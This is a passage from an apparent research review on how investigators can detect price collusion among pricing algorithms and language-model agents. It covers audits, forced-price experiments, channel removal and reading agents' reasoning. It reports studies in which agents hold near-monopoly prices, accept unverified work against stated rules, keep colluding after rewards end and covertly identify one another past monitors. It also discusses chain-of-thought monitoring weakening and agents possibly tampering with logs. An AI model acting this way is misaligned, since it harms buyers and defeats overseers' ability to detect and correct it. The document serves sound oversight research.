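Lee appears to disagree with Keppo and colleagues about markets where the sellers' agents differ. Keppo and colleagues conclude that such differences make collusion fragile, and suggest that regulators encourage a diversity of algorithms. Lee found no significant difference overall between mixed markets (average index 0.31) and single-model markets (0.40). The effect of mixing models depended on which ones were combined.

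| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average of the same models' own markets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Gemini agents start with the highest prices, and both they and Claude agents mostly stop responding after the early rounds, so the price in a market with both models stays wherever it is by then. DeepSeek agents pull the price down further before that happens. The evidence for any single pair is weak. None of the differences remained significant in Lee's main test after correcting for seven comparisons, and the result for Gemini and GPT changed direction between two batches of ten runs. The drop in the market with all four models was almost identical in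 both batches.

Lee changed the model and kept the instructions and data the same, while Keppo and colleagues mainly changed the goal or the data and kept the model the same. When Keppo and colleagues did pair a 32-billion-parameter language model with a 14-billion-parameter one, the price barely fell, from 1.80 to 1.78, which agrees with Lee. They also paired a language model with a Q-learning algorithm, and these markets never settled. Lee saw the same instability in markets with GPT agents, where only 11 of 100 runs settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them. Requiring sellers in a marketplace to use different vendors' models could therefore lower prices or raise them. Differences in what sellers want and what they can see seem to keep prices down more reliably.

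The studies conflict over who profits. In Lee's markets, the model that kept the price up earned less than the models that followed it. When Gemini and DeepSeek agents shared a market, Gemini's charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek's charged 1.79, which gave the Gemini sellers an index of 0.59 and the DeepSeek sellers 0.87. In the one run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model first led the price and later undercut the smaller one. An investigator should not assume that the ringleader is the seller with the highest profit.

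### High prices without coordination

Many economists, including Harrington, use "collusion" only for strategies that reward rivals for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting them. Under that definition, a high index alone does not show collusion, because sellers can reach high prices in at least three other ways.

The first is failing to discover that a lower price would earn more. In the all-Gemini markets that ended at 3.00, each seller earned 0.03 per round. Under Lee's demand formula, any one of them could have earned 0.54 by dropping to 1.80 while the others kept their prices the same. Every Gemini agent had changed its price at least once in the first 30 rounds, so these sellers had experimented, but they evidently hadn't learned this.

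*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2026) proves that Q-learning algorithms can get stuck at a price. Suppose two sellers choose between a high and a low price, and every entry in their tables starts at zero. In the first round they choose at random, so there is a one in four chance that both choose the high price. If they do, they make a profit, and the entry for that price rises while the entry for the low price stays at zero, which makes them more likely to choose the high price again. If this continues until they stop experimenting, they will charge the high price indefinitely, because neither has learned what undercutting would earn. The same process can lock them into the competitive price. Chica and colleagues show that both outcomes have a positive probability, but they don't show that either is common.

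Researchers call high prices of this kind spurious collusion. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) found that algorithms without a memory of past prices reach them only if they update their prices at about the same time. Algorithms that could see their rival's current price kept prices high even when they updated at different times, so investigators have a reason to check when each agent sets its price. A law can unintentionally make sellers update their prices together. Since 2001, Western Australia has required petrol stations to change their prices once a day, all at the same time, and several studies have found signs of higher prices and tacit collusion there.

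Prices can also rise without coordination when firms misjudge how their rivals behave. Cho and Williams (2024), in *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion*, model two firms that care only about current profit. Each firm's price includes small random changes, and each firm estimates from past prices whether its rival reacts to it, though neither does. Occasionally, both firms happen to raise their prices at the same time. Each then concludes that its rival tends to follow, so a price increase looks less risky, and both raise their prices further, which appears to confirm the belief.

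Suppose production is free and each firm sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price). If each firm believes that its rival will ignore its price changes, both charge 4, the competitive price. If each expects the rival to match half of any change, they charge 4.80. If each expects the rival to match all of it, they charge 6, the monopoly price. At that point the prices stop rising together, random price changes weaken each firm's belief that its rival will match it, and the firms start to undercut each other. Their prices would look like those of a cartel that forms, breaks up in a price war and forms again. Cho and Williams conclude that joint increases to the cartel price don't prove collusion without further evidence, such as inside information about the algorithms. They also find that these episodes disappear as the number of firms grows, so the mechanism is a better explanation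 for two sellers than for four.

The third route does not depend on mistakes. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers whose customers all buy from the cheaper one and will pay up to 1. Seller A uses an algorithm that learns to do at least as well as the best single price would have done. Seller B picks its prices at random from a fixed list and never reacts to A, so it cannot threaten A. In the following example, production is free and B uses the prices below.

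| B's price | Share of rounds | A's price if it just undercuts this | A's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 40% | 0.99 | 0.396 |
| 0.70 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.380 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0.49 | 0.392 |
| 0.40 | 20% | 0.39 | 0.390 |

A will learn to charge 0.99. It sells only when B charges 1.00, but that earns slightly more than selling more often at a lower price. B sells in the other 60% of rounds and earns 0.31 per round. Buyers pay 0.71 on average, although ordinary competition would push the price close to zero. B could earn far more in any one round by charging 0.98, but if it did so every time, A would soon learn to undercut it. B holds back because of how A learns. Earlier sections treated this kind of restraint as a sign of coordination, even though B's prices don't respond to anything A does.

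Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that prices come within a constant factor of the monopoly level whenever the first seller uses such a learning algorithm and the second does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. They also show that, for some pairs of such strategies, neither seller would want to switch. A law that banned only threats and punishments would allow these strategies.

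### Auditing each seller alone

Because high prices have so many causes, some computer scientists propose checking only whether each seller is pricing in its own immediate interest. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) defines a seller as non-collusive if its prices come close to maximizing its own profit in the market it faced. The paper measures this by regret, the extra profit per round that the seller would have made by pricing differently while everyone else's prices stayed the same. A member of a perfect cartel in Lee's market has a regret of at least 0.14, the profit per round it gave up by not undercutting the others.

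The simplest kind of regret compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. Hartline and colleagues show with an example that this is too lenient. Each buyer values each of two products at a random amount between 0 and 1, and buys the one that offers the better deal, if either is worth its price. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.10 and can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its rival, instead of undercutting.

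| Seller 1's prices | Profit per round |
|---|---|
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.66 for others (actual) | 0.178 |
| Always 0.30 | 0.128 |
| Always 0.60 | 0.171 |
| Always 0.66 | 0.158 |
| 0.30 for low-value buyers, 0.60 for others | 0.191 |

No single price would have beaten what Seller 1 did, so by the simple measure it has no regret. But every time it charged 0.66, it would have done better on average with 0.60. Calibrated regret captures this by allowing a separate replacement for each price the seller used:

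calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u(σ(pₜ)) − u(pₜ)].

Here pₜ is the price in round t, u is the profit in that round, T is the number of rounds, and σ is a rule that replaces each price with another. Seller 1's calibrated regret is 0.191 − 0.178 = 0.013.

This measure allows sellers' prices to move together. Hotels in a business district all charge more on weekdays because demand is higher, and each one is right to do so. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) point out in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* that an audit using this measure would pass the learning seller in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* but catch the other seller. In the example above, Seller B earns 0.31 but would have earned 0.98 by always charging 0.98 against A's 0.99.

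An auditor never sees what a different price would have earned, so the method estimates this from the seller's own price experiments. For each round, the seller records the probability that its algorithm gave to each price, the price it charged and how much it sold. If the algorithm charged 0.60 with probability 0.1 and sold 0.3 units, the auditor enters 0.3 / 0.1 = 3 units for that price. The auditor enters zero for 0.60 in rounds when the algorithm charged another price. Over many rounds, the average of these entries approaches the average amount the seller would have sold per round at 0.60. The auditor then estimates the calibrated regret, adds a margin of error and passes the seller if the total is no more than twice a target r. A seller with too little data fails because its margin of error is too large.

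### How much data an audit needs

The 2024 paper proves that the test gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α, for sellers whose regret is either below r or well above it, if the number of rounds is at least

T = 2 ln(2k²/α) × (k p̄ / r)² × (1/π + 1)²,

where k is the number of possible prices, p̄ is the highest price and π is the lowest probability with which the algorithm tries any price. For the three prices in the example, let r be 0.0065, half of Seller 1's regret. With 95% confidence and each price having at least a 5% chance in every round, the formula requires about 480 million rounds, or more than 900 years at one price a minute. Halving the experimentation would nearly quadruple that number, but more experimentation costs the seller profit and so adds to its regret. The formula guarantees accuracy in the worst case, and a real audit might manage with much less. Hartline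 and colleagues accept that the requirement is large and recommend the method for online markets with very frequent sales.

Their 2025 version no longer requires a seller to try every price. A shop may have good reasons to avoid some prices, for example by choosing 2.99 over 3.00. For a price the algorithm had no chance of choosing in a given round, the auditor assumes the highest sales the data allow. Since a higher price cannot attract more buyers, these are the estimated sales at the next lower price the algorithm might have chosen. If there was no lower one, the auditor assumes every buyer would have bought. The seller passes if its regret is low even under these pessimistic assumptions. The formula for T stays the same, but π now covers only the prices the algorithm uses.

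That is still a problem for agents like Lee's, which mostly settle on one price and stop experimenting. If an honest agent charged the competitive price every day with certainty, the auditor would have to assume that any lower price could have won the whole market, and the agent would fail the audit. To pass, its operator would need to add occasional random price cuts. A language model also doesn't normally report the probability of each price, though an operator could estimate it by running the agent many times on the same history.

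### What unknown costs can hide

An auditor who does not know a seller's cost has to give the seller the benefit of the doubt, so the test uses the cost, within a plausible range, that makes the seller's regret lowest. Because high prices are reasonable for a seller with high costs, a wide range makes the test easy to pass.

Hartline and colleagues demonstrated this with two Q-learning sellers that were given their true costs, 0.10 and 0.20. The most profitable competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55, but the algorithms usually ended at 0.60 and 0.65. After a million rounds, the first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost and 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its true cost, but pass if the auditor thought its cost could be 0.30.

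In Lee's market, the monopoly price of 2.05 would be the competitive price if each unit cost 1.74 instead of 1.00. An auditor who could not rule out a cost of 1.74 would have to clear even a cartel charging the full monopoly price. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the industry, and note that vendors of pricing tools could log the costs their customers enter. Supplier invoices might be enough to establish costs for a shop that resells goods, but the cost of a hotel room or a software subscription is harder to determine.

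### Whether an audit can show a link between sellers

The audit examines one seller at a time, so neither a pass nor a fail shows whether sellers are connected. Two competitors could exchange confidential demand forecasts every morning, each set the price that is best for itself, and both pass. As with the tests for bidders, a seller with no link to anyone could fail because its agent is bad at pricing. The Gemini sellers stuck at 3.00 have a regret of about 0.51, more than three times that of a seller in a perfect cartel.

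Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that poor optimisers will fail their test, but reply that good pricing algorithms are readily available, so a firm has no sensible business reason to use a bad one. This is a fair answer for a large retailer with its own pricing team, but a weaker one for a small shop that rents a language model agent and cannot tell that its prices are too high. The shop's customers are still overpaying, which may justify making the shop change its agent, but not treating the shop as a cartel member.

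The deeper disagreement is about whether a regulator should look for links between algorithms at all. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that some links are unavoidable. When two algorithms learn from their own profits, the same past rounds shape both, so each one's choice can carry information about what the other will do. They prove that, for a broad class of learning algorithms, there are games in which players who make full use of this information keep gaining from it and do better than they could with any fixed choice. A rule against every exchange of useful information between algorithms would therefore also forbid some honest learning.

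The proof establishes that such games exist but does not show that ordinary pricing markets are among them. Hartline and colleagues cite work in which common learning algorithms reach the competitive outcome in certain price competitions, so the problem would not arise there. They direct the argument at recent laws in California and New York, among others, but it has little bearing on California's AB 325, which still requires an agreement or coercion.

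This approach treats holding a price above the level that suits a seller's own interest as the conduct of a single firm, so a regulator could forbid it without identifying a second firm that took part. American cartel law does not cover a firm acting alone, so legislators would have to pass a new rule before a failed audit could be an offence. Until then, a failed audit gives an authority a reason to investigate why the seller's agent prices as it does, for instance by forcing a rival's price down and watching how the agent responds, or by reading the agent's reasoning.

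## Testing agents by changing their circumstances

If an investigator changes one agent's circumstances and nothing else, a second agent with no connection to the first should behave as before. The investigator should make the change at a random time, so that it doesn't coincide with news or costs that affect both agents.

Such an experiment can separate explanations that observation could not separate in the earlier example of two shopping agents. Whether the agents read the same review site or the second copied the first, the second recommended the watch on 82% of the days when the first did. Now suppose the investigator makes the first agent recommend the watch on randomly chosen days. If the agents merely read the same site, the second will recommend it on only 50% of those days, as it does on average anyway. If it copies, the figure stays at 82%. Statisticians write do(A) for an action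 that someone imposes on an agent. Without a link from A to B,

P(B | do(A)) = P(B),

however closely a common cause ties the two together in ordinary records.

With sellers, the form of the response matters too, because competitors also react to one another's prices.

### Forcing one seller to change its price

Calvano and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind on their Q-learning algorithms. They let two algorithms settle on high prices, then forced one to charge, for a single round, the price that would earn it the most in that round. The other kept following the strategy it had learned, and the first returned to its own strategy in the next round. Across 1,000 simulations, the rival typically responded by cutting its own price, and both then returned to the old price level, mostly within five to seven rounds. From a starting price of 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54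 regardless of the size of the forced cut. In more than 95% of cases, the algorithm forced to cut its price lost more in the following rounds than it had gained from the cut.

Cutting a price in response to a rival's cut is weak evidence of coordination by itself, because a competing seller would do the same. Under the demand formula in Lee's market of four sellers, a seller that maximises its profit in each round would charge about 1.60 while its three rivals charge 2.05, and about 1.46 if one of them dropped to 1.50. The return to the high price is harder to explain as competition, because once the rival went back to 2.05, a competing seller would go back to only 1.60.

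A seller's reaction to a price cut can also help an investigator who doesn't know the sellers' costs. If each unit cost 1.74, the price of 2.05 would be competitive, and a competing seller would respond to the same cut by lowering its price only to about 2.01. A seller that drops to 1.46 either has lower costs or is selling at a loss.

Calvano and colleagues concluded that the algorithms had learned to punish price cuts, partly because after a small forced cut, both algorithms then charged even less than the forced price. They thought this would be strange if prices were just settling back after a disturbance.

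Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that algorithms also start price wars after a rival raises its price. Some algorithms settled on outcomes worse than competition and penalised departures from them. Epivent and Lambin accept that such reactions can be part of an equilibrium, but a human cartel would have no obvious reason to attack a member for charging more.

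*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated both experiments on 1,024 pairs of algorithms. When one algorithm was forced to cut its price, its rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs. When one was forced to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival still lowered its own price in 960 pairs, from 1.78 to about 1.51 on average. A competing seller would have charged slightly more. The price war after a rise also weakens the argument from small cuts, since it shows that prices can overshoot even when neither seller has undercut the other.

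The algorithms' short memory may also explain why prices return to their high level. Each algorithm sees only the two prices from the last round, and with 15 possible prices there are 225 combinations. Once learning stops, each combination always leads to the same next one, so prices must eventually repeat. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs, every combination led to the same final price or cycle, so prices would return there after any disturbance. Pairs with randomly filled tables returned to their earlier prices in 70.4% of trials, compared with 99.2% for trained pairs, so a return is only about 1.4 times as likely from trained pairs as from random pairs. The speed of the return is more informative, because trained pairs took about 5 rounds and random pairs about 14.

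Some ways of undercutting would also have been profitable despite the threat of a price war. A single price cut lost money in 92% of pairs, as Calvano and colleagues had found. But an algorithm that planned a series of prices against its partner's fixed strategy could have raised its profit by 17.5% on average. In five pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained until their strategies were stable, the possible gain was still 10.4%. They conclude that prices stayed high because the algorithms never tried the profitable deviations.

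*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) defends the punishment interpretation. It finds a pattern of punishment and return in every simulation that reached an equilibrium, so the pattern did not come from averaging over different runs. But its test also forces a price cut, so it does not answer the objection about price rises.

Both interpretations imply that the algorithms are linked, because one changed its price when someone forced the other to. The interpretations differ on whether the reaction serves to protect the high price. A better experiment would force rises as well as cuts, vary their size and length, and start from the competitive price as well as the high one. If rivals react strongly to cuts from a high price but not to rises or to cuts from a low price, punishment is a good explanation. The experiment also needs a comparison group. Conjeaud and colleagues,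 for example, compared trained algorithms' reactions to price cuts with those of untrained ones.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) applies similar analyses to language models, whose reactions may be hard to detect. In the later rounds of Lee's markets, Gemini and Claude agents responded to a new undercut about one time in five. If three rivals each respond independently at that rate, a single forced cut will produce no reaction about half the time. Gemini agents changed their prices, for any reason, in 8% of later rounds. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% rate from an 8% rate, an investigator would need a little over 40 forced cuts and as many undisturbed rounds.

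### Adding or removing a channel

Another approach is to change whether agents can communicate or observe one another. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a private channel to see whether they would misuse it. In one task, agents acting for software engineers divide up tickets, and each knows privately which ones suit it. They are supposed to maximise the team's total score. All agents talked on one public channel, and in every run except the controls, two randomly chosen agents could also talk privately. Their instructions were otherwise the same and did not suggest colluding.

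Nakamura and colleagues compared the two conditions for 19 models, using the same 10 random seeds in both. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5. To measure gains from actions, they calculated how much more each agent could have scored by choosing differently while the others' choices stayed the same. The pair had an advantage if this shortfall was smaller for its members than for the other agents.

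| Effect of the private channel | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion rating of conversations | +0.51 | 0.35 to 0.71 |
| Advantage from actions | +0.31 | −0.52 to 1.19 |

Collusive talk rose reliably, but gains from collusive action did not. The pair's advantage rose in 11 of the 19 models, but at least that many would rise about a third of the time if the channel had no effect and rises and falls were equally likely. When instructed to maximise their joint score, the pair increased their advantage in 15 models, so the measure can detect collusion when agents pursue it.

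Nakamura and colleagues then ran one model, GPT-4.1 mini, on 50 seeds and found a statistically significant advantage of 2.18. But they had picked this model because its first results were high, and they describe the finding as exploratory.

Even the result for talk calls for caution. Only two models' ratings rose by a full point or more. One of the three rating scales lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion, so the private channel itself may have raised the scores. In an example that the paper labels unprompted collusion, an agent claims a task that suits it and proposes that the two agents avoid duplicating work. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk. A second public channel would have been a useful control.

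To find out whether deployed agents are already using a channel, an investigator has to remove it, because adding a new channel only shows what agents might do with it. A marketplace could hide rivals' prices from the four sellers' agents, delay those prices or replace them with averages. In Conjeaud and colleagues' simulations, algorithms that saw only their rival's average price since their own last update did not collude unless they mostly updated at the same time.

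If prices stay high after agents can no longer see their rivals' prices, the agents might still have learned a strategy that keeps them high. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, found that algorithms can learn reward-and-punishment schemes that do not depend on the rival's actions, which he calls self-punishment. Hiding prices would not disrupt such a scheme, so the test could wrongly suggest that the high prices were harmless.

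The investigator could hide the bestseller ranking from ten of the twenty shopping agents, chosen at random. If the ranking had caused the agreement, fewer of those ten should recommend the watch. One trial of this size would provide little evidence, so the investigator would have to rerun the agents many times. For example, if fifteen of the twenty agents still recommended the watch, the most uneven split possible between the two groups would be ten out of ten against five out of ten, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time.

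### Replacing a partner or erasing memory

An investigator can also replace one agent and see whether the other changes. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired each of their pricing algorithms with a partner from a different training run. Measured by price, the average collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The algorithms had learned to price high with a particular partner, and their strategies worked poorly with others. In Calvano and colleagues' earlier version of the test, the algorithms continued to learn after the switch. Their profits collapsed, then rose again, and learning ended in less than a tenth of the original time.

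*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that language model agents may behave quite differently. Two agents each checked a piece of code and then decided whether to accept the other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept only if it had seen the other's complete log. Logs were at least 2,000 characters long, but messages were limited to 200, so an agent that followed the rule always had to reject. Accepting usually earned more, because the work was usually correct. Cahyono counted an episode as collusive when both agents accepted.

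Once a pair had done this twice, Cahyono saved its history and continued from it several times, changing one thing each time. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The percentages below cover up to five further episodes.

| Change | What the figures measure | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Both accept | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward ends and agents know it | Both accept | 56% | 100% | 97% |
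| Reward ends, one agent replaced | Remaining agent accepts | 73% | 99% | 56% |
| Reward ends, one agent replaced | Newcomer accepts | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward ends, both memories erased | Both accept | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion mostly continued after the reward ended. Replacing one agent stopped the pair from colluding, but the remaining agent often kept breaking the rule alone. If the reward continued, collusion could start again with the newcomer. Among GPT-6-Luna pairs, this happened within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded, whether one or both agents were new.

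The replacement test also shows how far each agent's behaviour depended on its partner. DeepSeek agents had accepted every time with their old partners and no reward, and 99% of the time with newcomers. By the counterfactual criterion, these were mostly pairs of agents with the same habit. The acceptance rate of Gemini agents fell from 100% to 56%, so their behaviour clearly depended on the partner. GPT-6-Luna agents were in between, with a drop from 88% to 73%.

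Memory sustained the behaviour in all three models, but in different ways. When Cahyono stopped the reward and deleted only the past messages between the agents, joint acceptance fell to 0% for GPT-6-Luna and 45% for Gemini, but stayed at 100% for DeepSeek. When Cahyono allowed complete logs through the channel, the agents read them and rejected nearly all the planted faulty work. Before that, they had adapted to a rule they couldn't satisfy, which makes their behaviour a milder kind of collusion than a price cartel.

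Cahyono also tried the method on markets, where it worked badly. In three simulated markets with two GPT-6-Luna sellers, both firms' prices had settled in a range around the monopoly level. When no agent was replaced, prices stayed in that range in all 30 later rounds, but when a fresh agent took over one firm, they stayed there in only 9 of 30. The fresh agents had opened with prices above the monopoly level, so an investigator who recorded only whether the old pattern had broken might have thought a cartel had ended, and would have missed that buyers were paying more than before.

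In a simulated auction, Cahyono erased the sellers' memories, but they kept asking the same price because they could read it in the public trading record. Testing the four sellers in Lee's market this way would therefore also require removing the table of recent prices from each agent's prompt.

### What each explanation predicts for the four sellers

No single intervention separates all six explanations for the high price. The table gives the usual prediction for each.

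| Explanation | Force one seller to cut its price | Hide rivals' prices | Replace one agent with a different model | Erase all price histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared costs or news | Others barely react | No change | Newcomer reaches a similar price | Old price returns |
| Shared model or prompt | Others barely react | No change | Newcomer's price differs, others stay put | Agents return to their usual price |
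| Focal point | Others keep the round price | No change | Newcomer may choose the same round price | Round price returns |
| Mutual adjustment | Others cut, then may return | Prices drift apart or fall | Others' prices change too | Agents start adjusting again from their opening prices |
| Concealed signals | Others react if the signal changes | Coordination fails if prices carry the signal | Coordination fails if the newcomer can't read the signal | Coordination fails if the agents had worked out the code together |
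| Hidden operator | Others do what the operator wants | No change | No change if the operator instructs the newcomer | Operator's instructions restore the price |

When agents act alike, it is hard to tell whether they share costs or share a model until someone replaces one of them. A focal point and a shared habit also produce similar behavior, but the investigator could separate them by changing the reward for matching, as Ballestero and colleagues did. A hidden operator can make agents imitate almost any of these patterns, so ownership records are more useful than experiments for detecting one.

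The predictions also assume that the fresh or replaced agent is otherwise competent. If a newcomer sets an absurdly high price, as in Cahyono's market, the others may raise theirs simply because they face less competition.

### Practical limits

An investigator rarely controls all the agents. Each operator can change its own agent's memory or model, and a marketplace can change what it shows to sellers. Outsiders usually need the owner's cooperation or a legal power to make such changes. A single cooperating seller can still help a lot by cutting its own price at random times and recording what the others do. It should not arrange price rises with its rivals as an experiment, since that could create the agreement the investigator is looking for.

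Experiments in a live market also affect people who have not agreed to take part. When one of Lee's sellers cuts its price from 2.05 to 1.50, buyers pay less, but each rival loses more than half its profit for the round. If the seller instead raises its price to 2.50, its own profit falls to about 0.06 and its customers pay more or go without. Forty such rounds could cost far more than one. With shopping agents, the investigator can stop each run before the agent places an order, so no customer receives a worse watch because of the test.

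Running copies on rented computers avoids this harm, but the copies may not behave like the deployed agents. In Cahyono's experiment, most pairs that kept their memories went on colluding after the reward ended, but none of the pairs that lost their memories did. A fresh copy with the same model and prompt would have passed the test. Even a partial history may be too little. In a small trial with five GPT-6-Luna histories, agents that could remember only their last two episodes stopped colluding as soon as the reward ended. The investigator should therefore ask the operator for the agent's complete saved history and continue from there, as Cahyono did. A fresh copy provides good evidence about the model's habits but weak evidence that the deployed agents are innocent.

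A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Nakamura and colleagues did not measure this, but they used interactive tasks modelled on real work, and in earlier research models were less likely to recognise such tasks as tests. A rival's price cut is ordinary and should arouse little suspicion, but an unexplained private channel might make a model suspect a test. When Cahyono told GPT-6-Luna agents that their partner was new, they accepted unverified work as often as before, and none of their stated reasons for their verdicts mentioned the replacement. This is mildly reassuring about one model in one task, but an agent may not mention everything that influences its decision.

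## Reading agents' reasoning and internal states

Outsiders usually see only an agent's price or recommendation. Its operator can often also read the reasoning the model wrote before acting. The model's developer, or anyone else who runs it on their own computers, can also record the numbers the network calculates as it processes text.

Written reasoning can save an investigator a lot of time. If fifteen shopping agents each wrote that they chose the same watch because it topped the bestseller list, the obvious next step would be to rerun them with the list hidden. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that current systems are still fairly bad at concealing what they do. Recent incidents in which AI agents hacked companies left a lot of evidence in reasoning and logs. Rein warns that this evidence is only useful if the agents cannot tamper with the systems that record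 it.

### When honest reasoning accompanies high prices

An agent can describe its pricing accurately and still charge far more than the competitive price. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had nine models set prices for 300 rounds in simulated markets, with every seller in a market running the same model. Each agent saw the last round's prices and its own total profit, and had to reason step by step before choosing a price. They prompted the agents to pursue long-run profit, and in some runs added that a lower price might attract customers.

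For each two-seller run, Lee and Park compared the causes the agent named with the causes they could find in the data. A separate model read the agent's reasoning and listed every claim that one thing affects another, such as a rival's price affecting sales. Lee and Park checked this extraction by hand on 40 texts and found that 87% of the listed claims were correctly extracted and that the list included 93% of the claims made in the texts. They kept the claims that appeared in at least 5 of the 300 rounds.

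To find causes in the data, they mainly used Granger causality, which asks whether one series helps to predict another. For two sellers' prices A and B, the test fits

Aₜ = a + Σ bₖ Aₜ₋ₖ + Σ cₖ Bₜ₋ₖ + error,

where k runs over up to five earlier rounds. If including B's past prices significantly improves the prediction of A's price, the test counts B's price as a cause of A's.

The match score in the table rises towards 1 as the stated and measured causes agree more closely. Lee and Park also checked whether an agent's reasoning sounded competitive, cooperative or neutral, and whether the agent priced below, above or close to its rival's last price. The gap score is 0 if the reasoning and the prices have the same mix of stances, and 1 if they have no stances in common. Both scores come from the two-seller markets, and the collusion index is the profit scale described earlier.

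| Model | Index, two sellers | Index, three sellers | Match of causes | Gap in stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.23 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | −0.30 | −0.55 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | −0.82 | −0.68 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Gemma 9B | −0.89 | – | 0.68 | 0.33 |
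| Qwen-2.5 32B | −1.13 | −0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

GPT-5 described the causes most accurately, yet its profit in two-seller markets was more than halfway from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came close to a perfect cartel, described the causes less accurately, but its prices matched its stated stance well. Across the nine models, Lee and Park found no significant relationship between accurate reasoning and the collusion index, though nine models are too few to rule out a moderate one.

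An agent can reason honestly and still charge high prices. It might write that its rival has charged 1.80 for ten rounds and would probably match a cut, and that both would then earn less, so it will stay at 1.80. All of this could be true, and a patient human seller might think the same. A monitor that searches for lies or plans to collude would find nothing. But an investigator could still learn from the reasoning which rule to test, and could test it by cutting the rival's price and checking whether the agent follows.

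Lee and Park conclude that reading agents' reasoning cannot be the only safeguard against collusion, and their results support this. In the paper's subtitle, they make the stronger claim that such monitoring "cannot detect" collusion. But they never asked a monitor to read the reasoning and pick out the high-priced markets, and they think a regulator could recognise coordination in the Claude models' reasoning.

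Comparing the influences in agents' reasoning with those in their prices also works badly once prices settle. In one three-seller market, the Sonnet agents' reasoning referred to every rival, but only one of the six possible influences between sellers was detectable in the prices. Lee and Park count this as a mismatch. However, Sonnet agents could reach a price near the monopoly level within 20 rounds and then hold it. Steady prices contain no reactions to measure, even if every agent would immediately match a rival's price cut.

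### When the reasoning is missing

An agent's failure to mention coordination is weak evidence that it isn't coordinating. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that had to accept or reject each other's work. As in Cahyono's experiment, a length limit prevented the agents from checking the work properly. At least one agent accepted it anyway in 229 of 480 rounds, which Rose and colleagues counted as collusion. The agents put collusive reasoning into words in only 2 of those rounds. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that the other 227 may include bad judgement, but a monitor that relied on an admission would have missed any collusion among them.

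Agents can also deliberately hide their coordination. *Who Else Is In?* (Kaushik, Sivaprasad and colleagues, 2026) found that monitors reading a public channel often missed agents that were covertly identifying one another.

Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. In 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended monitoring it but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. In December 2026, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reported that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems were weakening. The technical report behind it, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some were weakening faster than expected.

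One of AISI's tests measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had solved only problems that would take the student about 6 minutes or less. Deciding whether to match a rival's price is much easier, so such a model could do it without leaving a written trace.

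### Measuring shared information

Reasoning that a model does not write down still has to happen somewhere in the network. As a model reads, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations or hidden states. If two agents are linked, something about one agent's hidden states should help to predict the other's. Mutual information measures how much:

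I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of the two agents' states. The result is 0 if the agents are statistically independent.

In the earlier example, two shopping agents each recommended the watch on half of all days. Both did so on 41% of days, neither on another 41%, and only one on the remaining 18%. Their mutual information is

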